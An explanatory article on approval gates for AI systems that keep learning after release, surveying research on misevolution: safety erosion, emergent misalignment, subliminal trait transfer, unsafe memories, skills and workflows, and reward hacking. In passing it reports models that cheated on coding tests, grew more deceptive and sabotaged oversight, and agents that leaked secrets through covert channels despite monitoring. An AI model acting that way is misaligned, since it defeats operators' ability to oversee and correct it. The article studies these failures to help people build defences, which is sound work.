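# Human approval gates and cheap-to-reject updates for AI systems that keep learning

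## How AI systems keep learning after release, and what an approval gate does

Most of the AI systems that people now use at work rely on a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of numerical settings called weights. Training sets the weights, and traditionally only the developer changes them afterwards, in occasional releases. Some newer systems also change between releases. They keep notes on earlier work, rewrite their own instructions or add tools, and at least one company adjusts a model's weights several times a day based on what its users do. *Continual learning* here means any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from experience gained after release, whether the system stores the change in its weights or outside them.

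An *approval gate* is a point that a proposed change cannot pass without a recorded decision to accept it. Governing a learning system with these gates requires that a person make the decision at every gate and that engineers build each change so that it is easy to reject.

### From a frozen model to a moving one

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the weights stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Developers collect feedback and train new versions on it, but they do this away from users and test each new version before swapping it in. Users therefore get the same model that testers evaluated,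 and the test results hold until the next swap.

The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens without the freeze. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and follows standard guidelines for secure code. After release, CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, the test report may be wrong in several ways. CodeBot has learned more about exploiting vulnerabilities from security researchers who discussed them for legitimate reasons (capability drift). Users have also pushed back against refusals, and many of them were professionals or just annoyed programmers. Because CodeBot is trained on user satisfaction, it has learned that pushback usually comes from harmless people, and it refuses less often (refusal erosion). It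 may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questioning typical of a safety test and to behave more cautiously there than elsewhere, in which case even a new test would give an inaccurate picture of its behaviour.

CodeBot drifts without anyone attacking it. But CodeBot is imaginary, and the piece doesn't estimate how fast a real assistant would drift. Even without an estimate, if a model's weights change after testing and nobody tests it again, the test report describes an earlier system, and how much the difference matters is unknown. Continuous testing only partly fixes this, because the model then learns from the tests too.

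A more modest fix is to bring back the freeze for each update. A copy of the system keeps learning, and the developer stops the copy and tests it before releasing it to users. An approval gate requires a step like this, because nobody can approve a system that is still changing. Freezing each update would address CodeBot's first two problems better than the third, which would also distort the test of a frozen copy.

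### What can change

The Oxford piece counts only weight changes as continual learning. It excludes systems that look things up in stored documents or past chats because one can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Much work from later in 2026 uses a broader definition. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system by six components (model, prompts, memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on all of these) and treats a change to any of them as an update. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) has a similar list of four. The broader definition seems better for governance because a new standing instruction can change a system's answers as thoroughly as new weights can.

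A change to the weights is the hardest kind to inspect. When the software company Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, the result is a very long list of changed numbers, which a person can judge only by watching how the new model behaves. An *adapter*, a small set of added parameters that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed, is no easier to read. An insurer could train an adapter on its own claims letters and later detach it, but couldn't tell what the adapter does by reading its parameters.

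Everything else belongs to the *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model that shape what it does, and here a person can usually read the change:

- A prompt changes when a support assistant gains a sentence in its standing instructions.
- Memory changes when GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stores a fact about a code repository together with a citation of where it found it.
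- A skill is a written procedure for a recurring job. Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, drafts skills from past sessions, as Google's *Auto Memory* documents.
- A new tool is a small program that the system can call. The research system Live-SWE-agent writes such utilities while it works on a bug.
- Harness code changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, another research system, where a model edits the agent's own source code and the system tests each variant on programming tasks.

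The Copilot, Live-SWE-agent and Darwin Gödel Machine examples come from *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Some experimental memories are not legible, because they consist of arrays of numbers that are as opaque as weights. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) separates revised instructions, stored experience and task coordination from revised executable code, and reviewing the code requires someone who can program.

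A reviewer can read a change and still be unable to predict its effect, because the reviewer sees the new sentence but not the thousands of situations in which the model will apply it. Changes also differ in how many tasks they affect. Zhou and colleagues point out that a misleading memory may affect only the tasks that retrieve it, while a changed rule for when to stop or how to check work may affect every task that passes through the harness.

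### What companies sell and what remains research

Zhou and colleagues list fourteen coding products that, as of September 2026, document some lasting update of this sort. Thirteen retain memory, skills or context. Three change how the harness organises work, though one of these is included partly based on announced features. None documents weight updates learned from a particular user's repository. They attribute this to cost and risk: one repository supplies thin and repetitive evidence, its private code could end up in weights that many customers share, and restoring an old set of weights also undoes every other change bundled into the new set.

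Products differ in whether a person must approve changes to an AI system's memory before they take effect. Gemini CLI's Auto Memory, an experimental feature that is off by default, holds every proposed memory and skill in an inbox until the user applies or discards it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, writes memories directly and leaves them open to inspection and editing, according to Zhou and colleagues. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and reorganises an agent's memory. The agent's developer can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

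At least one commercial product updates its model's weights based on use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the result against evaluation suites and deploys it if no significant regression appears. A cycle takes about five hours. The paper reports that, in comparisons on live traffic, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The operator, meaning the person or team with authority to accept or refuse changes, is the developer, Cursor, in this case. The paper does not describe a step at which a person approves a new version. Composer differs from CodeBot in that each version is fixed and Cursor tests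 it before users get it, so the old release cycle remains, with a shorter interval. Other firms sell tools for similar loops. Datawizz (2026) advertises retraining on production data with a check on real traffic before each release, though its press release is only evidence that a market exists and doesn't establish results.

According to the Oxford piece, continual learning at scale had not arrived for large general-purpose models as of January 2026. In June, *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still described current language models as largely static because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model could do before. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported in December that the reasoning models enterprises use do not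 learn continuously from the organisation's own know-how. That article profiles a start-up selling a remedy, which calls for some caution, but it agrees with the other two sources. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning within 2026.

Weight updates may also matter less than people expect. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel relays the argument that a model might not need them if it could hold six months of work in its context window (the text it can take into account at once).

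Research on models that edit their own weights is still at the preprint stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November preprint in which researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, graded answers on practice problems, and a programming workspace. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model ended five of the eight reported sessions under that protocol by withdrawing its edit. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way.

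### One gate, worked through

Take an online shop that runs a support assistant on a model it rents. Each night a background process goes through the day's conversations and drafts changes to the assistant's instructions. One morning it has produced this: *if a customer reports a damaged parcel, offer a refund without asking for a photograph.*

The background process is the *proposer*, though a training run or a person could also be one. The sentence is a *candidate update*, a change that has not yet taken effect, and the existing instructions are the *current version*. The operator is the shop's head of support, who works for the organisation deploying the model rather than for its developer. The gate is the step in the shop's software that keeps the sentence out of the live instructions until she records a decision.

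She can accept the candidate, and it becomes part of the current version. She can reject it. Or she can decide that thirty conversations are too few to go on and leave the current version in place while more come in, which is *deferral*. Zhou and colleagues write the rule in one line, where A is the version in use and Ã the candidate:

A(next) = Ã if the operator accepts, and A(next) = A(now) otherwise.

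Rejecting or deferring a candidate update leaves the assistant unchanged, but a deferred update still awaits a decision. In Gemini CLI, for example, undecided items stay in an inbox, and no session loads them.

Suppose she accepts, and within two weeks the number of damage claims doubles. She restores the earlier instructions, which is called a *rollback*, but this doesn't recover the money. Lonkar points out more generally that restoring a configuration cannot reverse actions already taken in the outside world, which is a reason to prefer refusing a bad update to undoing one.

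Her acceptance was then a *false acceptance*, because it let through an update that made the system worse. The opposite error, a *false rejection*, refuses an update that would have made the system better. It is much harder to notice, because the accounts show bad refunds but not the goodwill that quicker refunds would have earned. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) therefore measures false rejections with a "missed opportunity" rate. Among rounds with at least one candidate that truly met every requirement, this is the share in which the gate adopted no such candidate.

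A decision at the gate can be more detailed than yes or no. Zhou and colleagues separate validation (does the evidence support the change beyond the case that prompted it?), authorisation (who may change this part of the system?) and scope (where does the change apply?). The head of support could limit the scope by accepting the sentence only for orders under €50.

Software engineers have long worked this way, proposing, reviewing, merging and reverting changes to code under version control. A closer precedent is the continuous training that machine-learning teams do, described in Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*. A trigger starts a retraining run, and the team promotes or rejects the resulting version. Recent papers apply the same idea to agents under different names. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) calls it governed self-evolution and treats every durable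 update as an auditable change, while *When Validation Stops Learning* calls it update admission. Neither term means that a person must approve updates, and Zhou and colleagues allow for automatic checks, user approval, company policy or a mixture. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes the absence of step-by-step human approval in its definition of "self-evolving", so the shop's assistant would not qualify.

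### Approving an update and approving an action

Many agents already ask for approval before a risky step, such as making a payment or deleting a file. Approving an action decides one case, while approving an update decides a whole class of later cases. If the shop receives 400 damage claims a month, a supervisor who approves a refund decides one claim, but the head of support who accepts the new sentence decides about 4,800 over the following year without having seen any of them.

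A supervisor can judge the refund from the customer's order, but the conversations that prompted the update are only a sample, and perhaps an unrepresentative one. Zhou and colleagues make this point about code. Passing tests shows that a repair works under the conditions tested, but the lesson an agent draws from it may still be too general and do harm on the next task. A failed repair can also contain a correct diagnosis worth keeping.

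Updates can also change the rules for approving actions. A candidate update might read *refunds below €100 need no sign-off*, and accepting it would remove a check from every later refund of that size. Lonkar also worries that an update to a prompt or output format may alter the mechanism that later measures whether the system is doing well. So a firm that carefully approves its agent's actions still needs to decide on updates separately. It also needs to keep approving actions, since a sound instruction can produce a bad refund in an unusual case.

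### Why a human decision needs an easy refusal

A person at the gate has real authority only if refusing is practical. If the shop's proposer delivered one bundle a year, the refund sentence might arrive with forty useful corrections and a fix that the payment system required by Friday. The head of support could still reject the bundle, but she would lose the corrections and the fix, so she would probably approve it. When changes arrive as separate candidates and the current version keeps working in the meantime, she can reject the refund sentence without losing the other changes.

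Making updates easy to reject does little if nobody reviews them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agent memory that logs every change and can easily be restored to an earlier version. But if the deploying organisation lets dreaming write to memory automatically, a mistaken memory takes effect at once and stays until somebody notices it. Cursor can likewise drop a poor version of Composer and keep serving the current one, but by its published account, evaluation results determine which version it serves, and those evaluations cover only what the company thought to measure.

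Even with both parts in place, rejecting updates has some downside. Snowflake, which sells tools for this work, cites a study of 128 pairs of models and data sets in which 91% showed some degradation over time as conditions moved away from the training data. An operator who rejects every update keeps a version that people tested under conditions that have since changed.

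## What can go wrong when updates are accepted without review

An operator who accepts every update avoids running an outdated version but installs whatever the proposer produces, including harmful changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for when an agent improves itself in the ordinary course of its work and, without any attacker involved, ends up behaving in harmful ways that nobody intended. They tested changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps the agent follows), and found harm from all four.

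An operator can catch a bad candidate in four main ways: by inspecting the data behind it, reading the change itself, running the candidate on test questions (a behavioural test), or giving it to a small share of users first and watching what happens (a limited release). Every failure described below can get past at least one of these checks.

### Loss of safety training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so later training on another task can weaken them, and the score for the new task won't show the loss. Goemans and colleagues list accidental unlearning of safety training among the ways a safe model could drift after release, though they support this with an argument rather than an experiment.

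Shao and colleagues tested how safety changes in models that train themselves. In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. The researchers compared how published models made this way, from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, responded to harmful requests before and after the self-training. All of them became less safe. The researchers also reran the training for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. Another system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by choosing exercises that match its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and lost its earlier caution about phishing websites.

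Not all of this decline is lost safety training, because some of the Absolute-Zero models started as "base" models, which normally haven't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. SEAgent is better evidence of lost safety training because it started from a more finished model. The same is true of a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions and became less safe after training on AI-generated planning tasks.

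Inspecting the data would not have helped much, because safety fell even when the self-generated examples contained nothing openly harmful. Nobody can read the resulting weights either. A behavioural test could reveal the failure if it gives harmful requests to both the candidate and the current version. A test of coding skill alone might show only an improvement. It is also better to catch the failure before release, because the repair Shao and colleagues tried was weak. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

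### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it from code to ordinary advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

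Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked each copy 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned, but those trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every field. When the researchers asked a copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, it began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

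A model learns to imitate characters from its original training text, some of them unpleasant. The likely mechanism is that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, and those characters have other bad habits too. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appears when GPT-4o processes toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. These results support the explanation, although Wang and colleagues describe the full picture as complex.

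Later work finds the effect at substantial rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three models, one each on narrow medical, financial and sports data, then gave each model 168 prompts from outside its field, eight times each. Misaligned answers made up 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the responses, respectively. The paper also measured how training had shifted each model's preference between paired misaligned and aligned answers. All three models had moved towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten held-out pairs, even though the medical model had written the answers. Training on sport or finance seems to push a model in much the same direction as training on medicine.

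Reviewers can catch this failure by inspecting the data if the errors are easy to recognise. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. A reviewer who reads eleven random examples from a set that is one-quarter bad has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad example. But she also has to recognise it, which is harder when the error is subtle, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

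A behavioural test has to include questions on subjects outside the training data. An insurer that tests a new claims model only on claims would miss harmful answers on other subjects, such as the one about bank robbery. The test also needs a good variety of questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A short test might happen to use only questions where the damage is smaller.

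Developers can also check the model's internal activity. The toxic-character pattern rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural test still gave 0%. This gives an early warning to an operator at the company that built the model, but a business renting the model usually can't see this activity. If a bad update gets through, this failure seems easier to repair than the last one. Another 35 steps of training, on secure code, reduced measured misalignment to 0.1%, though on a broader set of questions some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

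### Traits that nobody can see in the training data

Harmful training data can look harmless even to a careful reader, so inspecting the data may miss them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case of this, which they called *subliminal learning*. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student has never seen the instruction or the word "cat", but when asked for its favourite animal it often says cat.

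A harmful trait could pass from one model to another in the same way. This matters because many proposers train new versions on text that an earlier model wrote. A reviewer could read every line of that text and approve it without noticing the trait.

How often this would happen in practice is less clear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per data set and varied the size of the adapter. LoRA, a common way of making adapters, adds to a block of original weights W₀ the product of two much thinner blocks of new numbers, B and A:

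W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r sets how thin the new blocks are, and α sets how strongly they count. The effect was weak at low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and faded again at high ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the top of the conversation. Before training, a Qwen model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of responses when given the same standing instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without them.

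Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable way of passing on behaviour. This is only partly reassuring for an operator, because ordinary customisation can create the conditions that favour subliminal learning. Adapters are the cheap and common way to customise a model, and a business might well train its adapter with the same standing instructions it uses in the live product. It is also unclear whether Nief and colleagues' explanation covers Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also tested only harmless preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results are limited evidence of how readily a dangerous trait would pass.

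Inspecting the data fails here, so the operator has to rely on a behavioural test. The test must use the live system's exact standing instructions, because a tester who strips them out to get a "clean" reading could remove what triggers the trait. It would also help to record which model wrote the training data, so that the operator can test that model too.

### Harmful habits from memories, tools and workflows

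An agent can become less safe while its weights stay fixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, describes how this can happen when an agent saves interactions that earned good feedback in its memory, then retrieves the ones that resemble its current task to guide its actions.

Agents that store memories of harmless work can become more likely to carry out harmful tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using agents built on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents practised ordinary web or household tasks and stored what they learned. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured the share they carried out. That share rose for every model on every test. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, a test for web-browsing agents, it rose from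 37% to 51% when the agent updated its memory as it worked.

Longer prompts alone can make models behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful tasks, almost the same as with no memory. It was therefore the content of the memories that had changed the model's behavior, and they recorded how to get things done but not when to stop.

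The researchers also read through cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half came from general procedures and 45% from steps that are fine in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. In the remaining 5%, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. On the household test, these formatting cases made up 26.5% of the total for GPT-4o and 38.9% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so part of the measured harm there comes from greater competence rather than lost caution.

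The effect can be much larger for coding agents. Shao and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat these memories as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues stored memories of refusals as well, which reduced the harm but made agents refuse legitimate tasks.

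A reviewer reading these memories one at a time would miss the problem, since each is harmless and often useful. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents became less safe as they retrieved more memories at once. The operator therefore needs to test the agent with its whole memory loaded, and to include requests it should refuse.

Tools are different because a flaw may be visible in the code. Shao and colleagues gave agents two similar jobs in a row, the first harmless and the second involving a security risk, to see whether a tool built for the first would cause trouble in the second. Across eight models and 25 test cases, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, the tool itself was faulty in a way that a programmer with security training could have spotted. In another 20% to 40%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely.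 For instance, one agent wrote a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer records, and reviewing the code at that point would not have revealed a bug. The agent later used the tool on medical data, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

Agents were poor at vetting tools written by others. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models declined to adopt them only 7.28% of the time. Telling the same model to check for safety first raised this to 69.0%, so automatic review can evidently help a lot, but it would still have let through almost a third of the projects.

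Changes to a workflow can look the most harmless. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve a coding agent over 20 rounds. The agent started with a single step that wrote an answer and ended with three independent attempts followed by a step that chose among them. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which is often the more harmful one when the request is harmful. A manager reading the new workflow would see three drafts and a selection, which is how many careful people work, so only a behavioural test would give her a reason to reject it.

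### Contaminated feedback or memory

The memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiment came from harmless tasks, but agents in real use also get harmful requests and sometimes comply. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent saves the way it carried out such a request as a skill. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to set up a routine that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. When a colleague innocently asks for the standard setup weeks later, the agent sets up the same routine.

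Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. Each run had 18 learning tasks, half malicious and half harmless. The researchers then wiped everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new tasks, and 15 caused harm. On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the new tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious learning tasks with harmless ones, this fell to 1.5%.

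Few operators would expect half of their users to be malicious, so the effect of a small number of malicious tasks matters. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, most of the increase in harm came from the first three of nine malicious tasks. Harm rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after those three and reached 41.3% after all nine. The 16.0% starting point is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update did not weaken the unsafe skill.

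Here the update is a written procedure, so the obvious way to review it is to read it. Behavioural tests can miss an unsafe skill if no test task retrieves it, but a reader can still catch it. On OpenClaw, the learning method SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills that no later test task happened to retrieve. The agent passed the test with those skills still in its library, where a future task might retrieve them.

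Reviewers can also miss unsafe steps. Mao and colleagues had an AI model rate each unsafe skill from 1 to 5 for how legitimate the unsafe step would look to a reviewer. For skills written by a method called AutoSkill, the averages were around 4. No humans took part in the rating, so it only suggests how human reviewers would do. A record of where the skill came from would help them, since a step that looks reasonable on its own may look less so beside the request that prompted it.

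Automatic checks at writing and again at retrieval cut harm in the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0% on OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods, but the share of new tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A less strict version gave 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. SecureClaw, a simpler rule-based security tool, did about as well as either on harm (4.7%) and better on completion (60.0%). Each average covers 150 new tasks, so the gap between 4.0% and 4.7% is a single task, and the results don't show that the more elaborate checks are worth their drawbacks.

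A single event can contaminate feedback. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. One simulated series with ten test queries is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why the head of support at the shop in the earlier example should ask what a proposed refund rule is based on. If the answer is one delighted customer, she can defer the update.

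### Learning to please the measure

The customer-service agent had also started doing what earned high ratings instead of what the company wanted, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. A learning system needs some measure of success, such as a rating, a test score or a sale, and the measure never matches the goal exactly. Where they differ, the system learns to do what scores well on the measure.

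Shao and colleagues tested how readily agents do this from memory alone. They wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of past actions and the feedback they earned, followed by a new request for which the historically popular action was wrong. In one medical case, the popular action was reassurance. When a user then reported having been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers tested seven models and had both an AI model and a person judge the responses. On average, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, with GPT-5 having the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response. Telling the models to treat memories only as references reduced the average to 51.4%.

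These histories were built to mislead, so the 71.8% measures how readily a model follows a false lesson already in its memory, not how often such lessons form in ordinary use.

Reward hacking in training can spread into other behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. A wide set of tests showed that the models had also become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Yet they scored 0% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so many approval gates would have passed them.

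A gate can make the problem worse if it uses the same measure as the proposer. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of the field, offer a way to calculate this. Suppose the proposer produces several candidates. Let r(k) be the risk of candidate k, q(k) its share among the proposals, and p(k) its share among the candidates that the gate selects. Then

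selection shift = Σ p(k)·r(k) − Σ q(k)·r(k).

In their example, two equally common candidates take harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases, an average of 20%. If the riskier one scores better on the task and the gate always picks it, the accepted risk is 30%, a shift of 10 percentage points from the average risk of choosing at random. The operator can only calculate this shift if she keeps the rejected candidates and tests them for risk too.

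A behavioural test can catch this failure when it measures something that the proposer wasn't trying to raise. A limited release also lets the operator look at consequences that no test question covers. If the shop gives its new refund policy to one customer in twenty, it can compare the money paid out on damage claims under the new and current policies. The head of support would learn very little from satisfaction scores, which would almost certainly go up.

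### Failures that the experiments leave out

Gong and colleagues classify the risks of self-improving systems by how they appear and by where in the system they arise. Five of their six forms of risk correspond to problems described above: contaminated experience, eroded safety properties, distorted selection, traits inherited from another system, and priorities that shift away from the intended goal. The sixth, errors that build on earlier errors, appears only over a series of updates.

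Two of the five places are largely missing from the experiments. One is the hardware and basic software a system runs on. Gong and colleagues give the example of an automatic repair to a chip design that passes its functional tests but weakens access control, and that engineers then reuse in later designs. The other is the update process itself, including cases where several systems adapt to one another. They cite work in which agents with fixed weights developed covert ways of communicating and leaked confidential information even though their messages were monitored.

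A change to the updating process is the more serious gap for approval gates. A revised rule for admitting skills could remove a security check from every later skill. The system might behave identically on the day of the change, so a behavioural test could find nothing wrong, and someone has to read the revised rule. Gong and colleagues also recommend that approval of such changes stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace.

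The table below matches each failure to the gate most likely to catch it. These matches are inferences from the experiments in this section, none of which compared all four gates on the same set of bad updates. The table leaves out hardware and the updating process, which these experiments did not test.

| Failure | Visible sign | Gate most likely to catch it (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of safety training | The system refuses fewer harmful requests, while task scores may rise | Behavioural test that includes harmful requests |
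| Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour | Malicious answers on subjects unrelated to the training | Behavioural test on unrelated subjects; data inspection if the errors are obvious |
| Trait passed on through another model's output | Nothing in the data; the trait appears in use | Behavioural test with the live system's exact standing instructions |
| Habits from harmless memories or a new workflow | The agent carries out requests that it used to refuse | Behavioural test with the whole memory and workflow in place |
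| Unsafe self-made tool | Missing checks in the code, or use on data it was not written for | Reading of the code for the first; behavioural test in new settings for the second |
| Contaminated feedback or memory | A saved rule or skill that traces back to a malicious request or one odd rating | Reading of the change together with the data behind it |
| Learning to please the measure | Ratings rise while the results they stand for get worse | Limited release, judged by a different measure |

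## The path of an update from proposal to release

One workable order for all of these checks has five gates: admitting the data, reviewing the proposed change, testing it offline, releasing it to a few users and releasing it to everyone. This sequence combines features of several existing systems. None of their published designs includes a human decision at all five gates, and some put the review after the offline test.

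The main example is a support assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US Department of Energy site that runs the supercomputers Polaris and Aurora. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant answers users' questions from the facility's documentation and how staff work out repairs when it answers badly. The facility is the operator, so it deploys the assistant and can change its harness, but these repairs do not change the underlying models' weights.

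The assistant often asked users for more detail even when the documents it had retrieved already contained the answer. The team drafted a candidate update to the assistant's standing instructions so that it would ask less often.

### Admitting the data

The input to this gate is a record of use. AskALCF logs each question with the answer, the passages the assistant retrieved, its tool calls and a retrieval score. A bad answer doesn't show what needs fixing, so a program applies 28 rules in a fixed order to assign the failure to one of five causes: missing documentation, failed retrieval, poor instructions, the model itself or a broken tool. It checks for outages first, so that a server failure doesn't count as a bad answer. Later it checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough to answer the question. If they didn't, it checks whether the answer existed anywhere in the documentation,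 to determine whether the search system needs work or someone has to write the missing page.

An AI judge then searches the documents separately and checks the diagnosis. It disagreed with the rules on 354 of 2,169 answers to users. It can overrule only seven types of rule, whose evidence it can check independently. Any other disagreement goes to a person.

The reviewer sees the evidence, the rule that produced the diagnosis and the judge's opinion. She can accept the diagnosis, correct it with a written explanation or mark the turn as unsuitable for evaluation. If she does nothing, the turn stays "uncertain" and the diagnosis does not count as accepted. Her decisions go into a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

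Jiang and colleagues ran their diagnostic program, before and after improving it, on 2,174 support turns. Failures that it couldn't attribute to any cause fell from 41.4% of turns to 14.2%. Most of that drop came from fixing one fault, which had often left the earlier version with no verdict on retrieval. These figures don't measure whether the outcomes the program names are correct. On 150 turns labelled by experts, the program agreed with them on 108 before the changes and 123 after. On the 52 of those turns kept out of the design work, agreement rose from 35 to 40. About two-thirds of the 150 were labelled by only one expert, and the other 2,024 turns had no expert labels, so the accuracy of the diagnosis across all traffic is unknown.

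Anulum's *Self-Improving Guard Loop*, the documentation for a tool that turns feedback into proposed updates, requires every piece of feedback to include the number of the event it came from and the identity of the person who reviewed it, so that an operator can trace a bad candidate to its source. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, recommends including randomly chosen conversations as well as hand-picked ones, because hand-picked examples cover only the problems the team already knows about.

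Gong and colleagues point out that an unsafe skill can persist after the operator deletes the material it came from, so filtering at this point is worth the effort.

### Reviewing the change

A candidate update enters the second gate as a specific edit with a stated reason. For changes to the diagnostic rules, AskALCF's reviewers propose one limited edit at a time and name in advance which turns should improve and which should stay the same. This stops anyone from choosing the turns that make the edit look good after running the test.

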